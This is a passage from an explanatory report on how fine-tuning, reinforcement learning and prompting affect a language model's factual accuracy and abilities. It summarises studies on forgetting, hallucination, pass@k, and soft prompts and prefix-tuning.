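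In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the typical disturbance grows with the overlap and with the square root of the number of new facts. The formula correctly ranks four kinds of invented name, from pure codes to pure recombinations, by the amount of forgetting that resulted from 10,000 of each (2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points). It is much less reliable at predicting the amount itself. Given the measured overlaps of 0.45 for codes and 0.71 for names, a million codes should cause more forgetting than 10,000 names, but they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their account predicts the order.

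They also tested two remedies, one of which was to train only some of the weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When the researchers trained the attention layers alone, the model learned the question format but only 1 per cent of the new facts, and kept 93 per cent accuracy on the old ones. Training the feed-forward layers alone had almost the same effect as training all the weights. Training only the attention layers therefore suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without changing the facts it has learned.

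The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts. The researchers trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then penalized the model for moving away from the copy's token probabilities, much like the penalty used in RLHF. The loss of old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 with self-distillation, and the quality of chat answers did not drop.

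These tests cover only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether SFT also teaches a model to guess about people it has learned nothing about.

### Fitting the example answers to the model

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues studied that kind of guessing in *Stick to What You Know*, using realistic conversations rather than isolated facts. They started with the base version of Qwen3 4B and 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from the public collection Open Assistant. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, checks each answer claim by claim before the model trains on it.

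An assistant model, GPT-5-mini, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. It writes five questions for each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. For the claim about Whitby, the questions might include "Where was Halvard Quennell born?" and "Which town did the lens grinder Halvard Quennell come from?" If the base model keeps naming Hull, GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the birthplace. If too little is left to answer the prompt, the new example is a refusal. About 79 per cent of the claims that needed stored knowledge passed the test.

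The researchers then trained the base model on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people, checking each claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The confidence filter in the table is a simpler method that deletes claims that the base model gives a low probability. Qwen 3 Instruct is the official assistant, which had far more training. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

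| Training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported (%) | Unsupported claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 9,000 |
| Confidence filter | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 2,000 |
| Qwen 3 Instruct | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5 | 4,000 |

Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and 2,500 supported ones. Most of the gain came from the model declining to write half the biographies, almost always those of people about whom the standard version had hallucinated. The biographies it did write contained about ten supported claims each, the same as before, although they were presumably of better-known people, so there is no sign that it knew more. The improvement looks much larger on one of the paper's scores, which rose from 34.1 to 76.4, because that score counts every refusal as fully accurate.

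Caution doesn't have to reduce the number of supported claims so much. The confidence filter removed nearly 3,000 unsupported claims while the number of supported ones hardly changed. The official assistant refused about as often as the Recall Rewrite model but made more than twice as many supported claims. However, its training differed in too many ways to identify the reason.

To isolate the effect of the claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers, but with different factual claims in those answers. With known claims only, the model refused 214 biographies, and 51.8 per cent of its claims were supported. With equal numbers of known and unknown claims, it refused 13, and 39.5 per cent were supported. With unknown claims only, it refused 4, and 39.1 per cent were supported. So example refusals have little effect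 if the other answers train the model to state unknown claims. Even an equal mixture removed almost all the benefit. The answers with only unknown claims were also, unavoidably, somewhat shorter.

The Recall Rewrite model also declined 66 per cent of questions about invented concepts, up from 44 per cent, but a larger share of its refusals were mistakes. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for creative writing. Training on rewritten examples had worked better than Olmo 3's official training on a broader set of subjects. On biographies, however, the official model did better after training on checked answers. It made more supported claims, and 51.8 per cent of its claims were supported, compared with 47.3 per cent for the model trained on rewritten examples.

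An earlier method skips the claim-by-claim check. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) kept human answers for prompts such as requests for stories, but trained the model on the base model's own answers to factual prompts. In Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, this raised the average share of correct facts in biographies from 44.7 to 49.5 per cent without making the model worse at following instructions. The base model scored higher, at 53.1 per cent, when prompted with five example biographies. Becker and colleagues found no benefit from the method in Qwen3 4B, where the share of supported claims was 34 per cent, slightly below standard SFT. A model's own answers can contain errors, and a model with 4 billion weights probably makes more of them than one with 70 billion.

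### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

So far a fact has counted as known if the model can produce it. But a model may store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish this failure from never having stored the fact. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

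In the storage test, the model received the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared, and had to continue it or answer a question about the missing fact. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task in most of eight attempts. In the recall test, the model no longer had the passage and had to answer four questions correctly, two in each direction. For Oasis, two questions were about where the band first played, and two were about which band first played at the Boardwalk.

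The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Small models more often lacked the fact altogether. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the version with 1 billion weights lacked 85 per cent of the facts, and the version with 27 billion lacked 23 per cent.

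Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact needed one success to count as stored and four to count as recalled. The facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in pretraining, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence about someone like Quennell, who appears on two obscure web pages.

The direction of the question also mattered. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the order of the article, but 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Researchers call this the reversal curse. When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers they couldn't produce. This counts against the common interpretation that the model never learned the link in reverse. Written reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap in recall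 between the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2.

Post-training can help with this kind of failure. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights with a right-or-wrong reward for short answers and no written reasoning. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent in Llama 3.1 and by 13 to 14 points in the other two models. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights gained 15 points.

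Before training, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question. Among questions where the model's most probable answer was wrong, training corrected about 84 per cent of those with at least 65 right samples, about half of those with 9 to 16, and 6 to 13 per cent of those with none. Given 256 attempts, the original model could usually find the answers that the trained model gave on its first attempt, so training had mostly turned answers the model could already produce into its most probable ones. However, a right answer among 256 attempts doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, since a model that keeps naming English ports will eventually name the right one. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions on which all three models started at or below about 5 per cent, training made no real difference.

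Yang and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those on fine-tuning. Their most useful training questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. These made up 18 per cent of the data but were enough to produce 83 per cent of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues used almost the same criterion to define unknown facts, and found that fine-tuning on them did harm. The results differ because SFT supplies the right answer and trains the model to reproduce it, whether or not anything in the weights supports it. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the answer itself, so training strengthens only what it could already do.

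Some reported gains in recall come from changes in how a model presents its answers. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, on questions from TriviaQA. The share of replies that exactly matched a reference answer rose by 27.1 points. When another model first extracted the answer from each reply, so that extra words didn't make a correct reply count as wrong, the gain was 9.9 points. Measured this second way, the gain was 4.2 points on Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, and 0.6 on SimpleQA, which could be chance.

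### Supplying a missing fact

If no stage of training has stored Quennell's birthplace, better recall won't help. The fact has to come from outside, and SFT can supply it. In an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, ordinary SFT taught the smallest model 94.6 per cent of the new facts, and self-distillation taught it nearly as many with much less forgetting. But the researchers measured learning on the same questions they used for training. A model that has learned to answer "Where was Halvard Quennell born?" may still fail to name him when someone asks which lens grinders came from Whitby.

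Continued pretraining trains the model to predict ordinary text again, using documents that state the fact in many wordings. One document might be a short biography that gives Quennell's birthplace, while another might list him among Whitby's craftsmen. Each wording gives the model another cue for recalling the fact. Becker and colleagues recommend continued pretraining or retrieval over SFT for new facts, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably. However, they didn't compare the methods.

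The results for popular and obscure subjects offer indirect support. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6 per cent from the popular pages but only 63.3 per cent from the obscure ones. Popular subjects probably appear in more texts and wordings, so a few mentions may be enough for a very large model to store a fact but not to recall it reliably. But continued pretraining is an expensive way to add a single fact. And if every document names Quennell before Whitby, the model may learn the link in that direction only.

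A developer can also edit the weights directly. Editing methods locate the layers where the model's representation of a subject most influences the answer, then calculate a small weight change that makes it produce a different answer. The memory account shows how an edit can also change answers about other subjects. Suppose an edit raises the score of "Whitby" by 10 for Quennell, and his key has an overlap of 0.7 with that of another lens grinder, who was born in York. Without any correction, the edit also raises "Whitby" by 7 for the other man, so the model will answer "Whitby" for him too if "York" was ahead by less than 7. Editing methods are designed to compensate for such overlaps, but this becomes harder as edits accumulate. An edit also tends to work in only one direction, because it attaches Whitby to Quennell's key, and a question that begins with Whitby uses a different key.

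Retrieval adds documents to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Lin and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning in the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. On average, 39.1 per cent of the facts in the model's biographies were correct without retrieval, and 55.4 per cent were correct with it. They then fine-tuned the model on the biographies written with retrieval and tested it, without retrieval, on a separate set of people. Accuracy fell to 35.7 per cent, lower than after fine-tuning on biographies the model had written without retrieval (37.9 per cent). Preference training that favoured the biographies written with retrieval over those written without it lowered accuracy to 23.5 per cent and raised the average number of errors per biography from 22 to 35. The examples had taught the model to write as if it had documents to draw on, even when it had none.

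The comparison shows that making example answers more accurate can make a model less accurate. It doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model learned facts about the people in its training set, because the test was about other people.

Even with retrieved documents, the biographies averaged 15.9 errors each. A search may miss the right page, or the model may add something the page doesn't contain. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, gave a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named one, although the paragraphs didn't mention it. A user can at least check such an answer against the page, which is impossible when the answer comes from the weights alone. For a fact like Quennell's birthplace, which few people ask about, looking it up also takes less work than training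 it in and doesn't risk disrupting other facts the model has learned.

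## Does later training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

A search program can give a model facts, such as a person's birthplace, but the model has to learn skills, such as solving a new algebra problem, through training. Researchers disagree about which stage of training provides these skills. Some hold that pretraining builds nearly all of a model's abilities and that post-training mainly selects among things the base model can already do, which is called elicitation. Others hold that post-training can build new abilities, especially through reinforcement learning in which the model's answers are checked. They point to programs that taught themselves Go and found strategies nobody had shown them.

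Both sides accept that post-training raises test scores, but a score can rise either because the model can do something it couldn't do before or because it now does reliably what it used to do rarely.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which states that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the even tone of a helpful assistant.

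Crowdworkers then compared answers to 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43 per cent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65 per cent. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In further tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

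These results depend on which answer a judge prefers, and that can be a poor guide to ability. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 per cent of GSM8K's test problems and the other copy 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o judged the LIMA copy's answer the better of the two 84.4 per cent of the time.

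The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. After 100 examples, the models had mostly stopped making formatting errors, but their reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 examples. Across several tasks and models with up to 70 billion weights, the score grew roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the task and the model. If b were 5, 32 times as many examples would double the score.

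So a thousand general examples are enough for style but not for arithmetic. The results don't show whether training added the arithmetic ability or brought out an existing one, because a model that used to solve a problem once in twenty attempts and now solves it every time improves about as much on an ordinary test as one that has just learned how.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, used wrong examples to separate the effect of an example's form from that of its reasoning. They fine-tuned the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 on eight three-line examples, each laid out correctly but containing a false sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. They then trained it on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. Given two attempts per problem, the model solved 69.3 per cent of the test problems, compared with 35.0 per cent after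 reinforcement learning without any examples and 60.7 per cent when starting from thousands of correct solutions.

Eight false sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they taught it the layout. The arithmetic came from either pretraining or the reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't show which. The exact ranking is also doubtful, because eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9 per cent, and it is hard to see why false sums should work better.

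### Counting what a model can do in many attempts

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. The measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After training, the chance rises to 60 per cent for 70 per cent of the problems and falls to zero for the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2 per cent and the trained model 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). With ten attempts, only one of which has to succeed, they score about 18 and 70 per cent. The trained model can't score above 70 per cent, and the base model overtakes it at the sixtieth attempt and scores about 99 per cent with 256.

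The formula applies to each problem separately, and the test score is the average of the results. Applying the formula to the trained model's average success rate of 42 per cent would give a score of nearly 100 per cent for 256 attempts and hide the problems the model never solves.

In this example, training made success thirty times as likely on most problems, but it didn't make any unsolvable problem solvable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross in the same way. They compared Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion before and after training on checked answers, testing them on mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one of their own runs, they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.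 The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Comparing which problems each model solved shows the same pattern. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

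Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The evidence for narrowing is weaker. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms after shorter training, three of the trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on the 821 problems when given 256 attempts at each, and all six did on an easier test. A safer conclusion is that long training on one subject can narrow the range, and that none of these runs widened it much.

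The model's habits from pretraining may limit what it can discover. Attempts that depart far from those habits usually fail, so training makes them even rarer. Go has far fewer possible moves at each turn than text generation has possible next words, and a Go program with no prior training can still win by chance.

The rise from 10 to 28 per cent matters to someone who asks a question once. The base model's 69 per cent is useful only if something can pick the right answer out of 256 answers, as a set of software tests sometimes can.

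Some kinds of post-training may still add abilities. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-weight model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. This form of SFT is called distillation. The distilled model solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. R1's solutions contained ways of reasoning that the smaller model hadn't produced by itself.

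Random rewards provide more evidence that later training brings out existing abilities. A reward unrelated to the answer can't teach a model mathematics, yet Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that it can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They explain that a model's more frequent answers receive more of the random rewards, so training on a few similar prompts reinforces its existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies are good. However, when they gave an Olmo 3 model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its GSM8K score fell from 86 to about 32 per cent. Their explanation doesn't easily account for this drop, since the model's answers were mostly right before the training.

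### Longer training

The run in the table lasted 450 steps and covered only mathematics. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 project, trained a model for much longer and on several kinds of task. Its developers suspected that earlier experiments had ended before the models could explore. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, describe ProRL's results as mixed, with new patterns of reasoning but some loss in pass@k.

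*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged training of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The training penalized drift from the starting model, but the developers periodically replaced that reference point with the current version, so the model could drift further in stages. If each stage made an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers, fourteen stages would multiply its odds by about a million. The model would still have to produce the answer occasionally to earn the reward.

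The reported gains were 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent in logic puzzles. The puzzles may have improved most because the starting model had seen fewer of them. But the gains don't establish whether the training added new abilities, because reweighting answers the model could already produce can raise a score by that much. The starting model was also a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, so it had already learned from a larger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning.

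*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports an experiment in which training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. Accuracy, scored without regard to format, rose from 30 to 41 per cent, which the study interprets as a modest gain in reasoning alongside a much larger improvement in format. The study also examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. However, it was already right in 23.5 per cent of single attempts at these problems, so the result is weak evidence about problems near the limit of a model's ability.

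### Lucky guesses

A model can also reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, and with many attempts this becomes likely. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that printed random numbers in this range would have a 64 per cent chance of giving the right answer to a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Measured by pass@k with that many attempts, it would solve most of the competition.

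Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had answered 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for 24 of them at least one right answer came from sound reasoning. On AIME, the count was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

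Wen, Liu and colleagues used a stricter version of pass@k, in which an attempt succeeds only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They used a language model with 8 billion weights to judge the reasoning. They compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with a version trained on checked answers. Yue and colleagues had found that, when only the final answer counted, the base model overtook this same trained model on AIME problems given enough attempts. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

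They also offer a proof that rewarding right answers improves reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90 per cent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 per cent, and half of the model's attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.55. Sound attempts average 0.35 above that and flawed ones 0.35 below, so training makes sound reasoning more likely. The proof assumes only that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, and that the attempts include both right and wrong answers.

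This result counters the claim that such training only teaches a model to reach the right number. It is weaker evidence that the training creates abilities, because the proof shows training increasing the share of sound reasoning in a model that must already reason soundly some of the time. The experiment also relies on a fairly small model to spot flaws in long arguments, although the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

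### What counts as within reach

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in a strict sense it can already produce almost any proof ever written. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore define an ability by what a model can produce within practical limits on attempts and computation. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviour already within those limits more frequent, and creation if it brings other behaviour within them.

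On this definition, whether training creates an ability depends on more than the method used. SFT creates one if its examples contain solutions the model would practically never find on its own, as in distillation. Reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model mostly brings out existing abilities, but it can create new ones when a search program, a tool or a reward for partial progress changes which attempts the model makes.

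Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete solution then appears about once in a million attempts. If a checker approves each step before the model continues, the model needs only about 40 attempts at single steps. Li and Liu call such cases barrier-crossing. Their paper presents an argument with no experiments, and whether a solution counts as within reach depends on how many attempts are allowed. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is out of reach with 256 attempts but within reach with a million.

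Clay and colleagues tested whether rewarding partial progress can achieve what a right-or-wrong reward can't. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the AIME problem about pairs of integers, with partial credit for each of the five steps. Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.9 per cent of attempts. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2 per cent, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2 per cent. Some of the successful solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution.

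The researchers take this as evidence that good rewards can teach behaviour that was almost absent. But a model that succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so by the standard of pass@k it could already solve the problem. When the researchers first lowered the success rate to zero by training the model to avoid the right answer, the model relearned some of the steps from partial credit but never the whole solution. They also tested the model on the same problem they trained it on, so the result doesn't show that it became better at other problems.

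In a simpler task, models had to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 0.5 per cent of attempts at the start. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10 per cent, and a reward for getting closer to the wording raised it to nearly 50 per cent. The unmodified Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and a right-or-wrong reward left its rate at zero.

### Component skills and whole solutions

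Reinforcement learning might also create abilities by combining skills that a model already has separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with artificial arithmetic problems, some suited to reasoning forwards and others to reasoning backwards. Reinforcement learning extended and selected strategies that models had seen in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it didn't produce a missing one. Models whose SFT examples contained only one strategy learned to apply it to problems of six to nine steps instead of two to five. Their accuracy then levelled off at about 60 per cent with forward reasoning and 50 with backward, because they barely improved on problems that needed the other strategy. A model that had seen both learned which to use.

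Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the starting model can carry out each component skill separately and how likely it is to produce a complete solution. If it has the skills and is likely to produce a complete solution, training makes successes more frequent. If it has the skills but rarely puts them together, it has to learn the combination. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first.

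The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu gave three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights different amounts of practice through SFT, then trained them with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of 150 test problems that each model solved within 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

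| Practice beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| First operation, 300 combined examples | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, 100 combined examples | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| Both operations, 300 combined examples | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

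In the third row, the models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the combined problems before reinforcement learning. Two of the three learned nothing from it because none of their attempts earned a reward. The third, Gemma, did learn. According to its training records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and it could learn from those few successes.

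A hundred combined examples changed the outcome by making complete solutions possible, though unreliable. Reinforcement learning then increased both the number of problems solved within 64 attempts and the success rate of single attempts. After training, these models could solve problems that they couldn't before, which is the opposite of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

The second row counts against half of the theory. These models still almost always failed at the second operation when tested on it alone, yet they used it correctly in some complete solutions and improved with training. The test of separate skills had missed something they could do. The chance of a complete solution explains most of the table by itself, and Qu accepts that measuring component skills hasn't yet been shown to predict more than that chance does.

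Qu also cites other work that favours new abilities. In one study, models that had learned two functions separately learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, although the researchers had left the combination out of earlier training. The models then applied it in new settings. In another study, reinforcement learning applied directly to half-trained base models also raised their scores when they were allowed many attempts, whereas the usual order, SFT and then reinforcement learning, mainly made existing solutions more frequent. This fits the idea that mid-training can prepare a model for later training.

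### The leading models

Most of this research uses models with no more than 32 billion weights, because reinforcement learning on larger models costs too much for most laboratories, as Wen, Liu and colleagues point out. Some of the findings should hold at any size. A model can't learn from a right-or-wrong reward when all its attempts fail, and a test with one attempt per problem can't show whether a model has gained a new ability or become more reliable at an old one.

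A larger base model probably solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more to reward. Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models also gained more from additional SFT examples. So a limit measured in a model with 7 billion weights does not apply to one many times its size, even if both learn in the same way.

The leading models' scores on mathematics and programming tests rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, which is compatible with both views. The rise could come from better pretraining, more reinforcement learning, or letting models write longer reasoning before they answer. Developers may also combine reinforcement learning with tools, search, step-by-step rewards and solutions from other models, and even Yue and colleagues would expect new abilities under those conditions. The developers don't publish how much each stage contributed. Outside researchers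 can't easily find out either, because they would need to give the base model hundreds of attempts at each problem, and developers of the leading assistants generally release only the finished versions.

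## How far can a prompt improve accuracy?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, so they can change only the prompt. The prompt affects the answer because the model generates each token based on all the text before it, including what it has already written. A user can supply information, specify the task, show examples, or ask the model to write out intermediate steps.

A prompt can give the model a fact that its weights lack only by including that fact, either in a document or in an example. Specifying the task changes which of its existing facts and skills the model uses. Reasoning in written steps can lead the model to a conclusion it has never stored, but only if it has the right facts to start from.

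### One question with five prompts

Suppose Halvard Quennell was born in Whitby in March 1831 and died in January 1902. A user asks where he was born and how old he was when he died. The replies in the table are invented.

| Prompt | Reply | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | "Hull. He died at 66." | Both answers are wrong |
| "You are a leading historian of lighthouses", then the question | "Quennell, a son of the great port of Hull, died at 66." | Changes the tone only |
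| "Say so if you are not sure", then the question | "I am not sure of either." | Removes both errors but supplies no answer |
| A page with his birthplace and dates, then the question | "Whitby. He died at 71." | Corrects the birthplace |
| The same page, then the question and "Work out the age step by step" | "Whitby. He turned 70 in March 1901 and died before his next birthday, so he was 70." | Corrects both |

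The persona contains no facts about Quennell. It could help only if the model had stored his birthplace and the mention of lighthouses happened to make it easier to recall. The request for caution is useful here, but the defensive prompts Huang and colleagues tested often removed right answers along with wrong ones.

When given the page, the model subtracted 1831 from 1902 and overlooked the months. Asking it to work in steps fixes that error, but without the page it would apply those steps to invented dates. A model that relies on the page will also probably repeat any mistake in it.

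### Examples in the prompt

Researchers use the term in-context learning for a model working out what to do from examples in its prompt. The text "Halvard Quennell:" could continue with a trade, a date or a place. If "Isaac Newton: Woolsthorpe" comes before it, a birthplace becomes much more likely. The example specifies the task and the format, but it contains no information about where Quennell was born.

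In-context learning can go beyond choosing a familiar task. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) cites experiments in which models fitted simple linear formulas to pairs of numbers in the prompt. The models had learned a general procedure in training, and the prompt supplied the data for it. Petrov and colleagues expected in-context learning to fail where no such procedure helps. For example, they expected that a model could not translate a language absent from its training data, however many translated pairs the prompt contained. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 counts against this prediction. With a grammar book, a word list and some sample sentences in its prompt, the model translated Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

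Examples in a prompt used to be a poor substitute for training. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant compared results on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 with a few examples in its prompt. T5, a Google model with 11 billion weights, scored 89.3 after its developers trained all of its weights on the tasks.

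### Soft prompts

Lester and colleagues used soft prompts to try to get some of the benefit of training without changing the model's weights. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt can contain any numbers, so it isn't limited to the lists that belong to real tokens, as a written prompt is.

To train a soft prompt, the researchers placed some of these artificial tokens before each training example and measured the usual penalty, −log *p*, on the correct answer. They then calculated how changing each number in the soft prompt would affect the penalty and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it, without changing the model's weights. They repeated this 30,000 times. In the largest T5 model, each artificial token has 4,096 numbers, so their standard prompt of 100 tokens has about 410,000, less than one twenty-thousandth of the model's 11 billion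 weights.

In small models, soft prompts did clearly worse than training all the weights. The gap narrowed as models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. The largest model did well even with a single artificial token, which suggests that it already had most of what the tasks required and needed only a signal to use it.

How well soft prompts worked also depended on how the model had been pretrained. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in text, and its answers always began with a special marker. Some mid-sized versions of this model never learned to give a valid answer on many tasks and scored zero. Soft prompts worked much better after the researchers trained T5 further on ordinary text continuation.

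A soft prompt is hard to inspect because its numbers rarely correspond to readable words. Making one also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't usually give to users of their assistants.

### What a learned prefix can't change

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced a related method that places learned numbers, called a prefix, in front of the input at every layer of the model. A prefix can influence the model more than a soft prompt can, and a soft prompt can influence it more than a written one. Petrov and colleagues asked whether a prefix could do everything that training the weights can.

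Their argument concerns the attention layers, in which a token divides its attention among itself and the tokens before it, in shares that add up to 1. If a prefix takes a share α, every other share shrinks by the same factor:

new share = (1 − α) × old share

Suppose a token gives three words 60, 30 and 10 per cent of its attention. A prefix that takes half leaves them with 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The first word still gets twice as much as the second. The layer's output changes in a similarly limited way:

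new output = α × (a vector set by the prefix) + (1 − α) × old output

The prefix shifts the output in a direction that doesn't depend on the user's text, although the text affects the size of the shift. Training the weights can change how much attention words get relative to each other, so that the second word gets more than the first.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. One had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. After further training of all its weights, it sorted them into descending order with 85 per cent accuracy. When given a learned prefix instead of further training, it never succeeded, because it kept attending to the smallest digits first.

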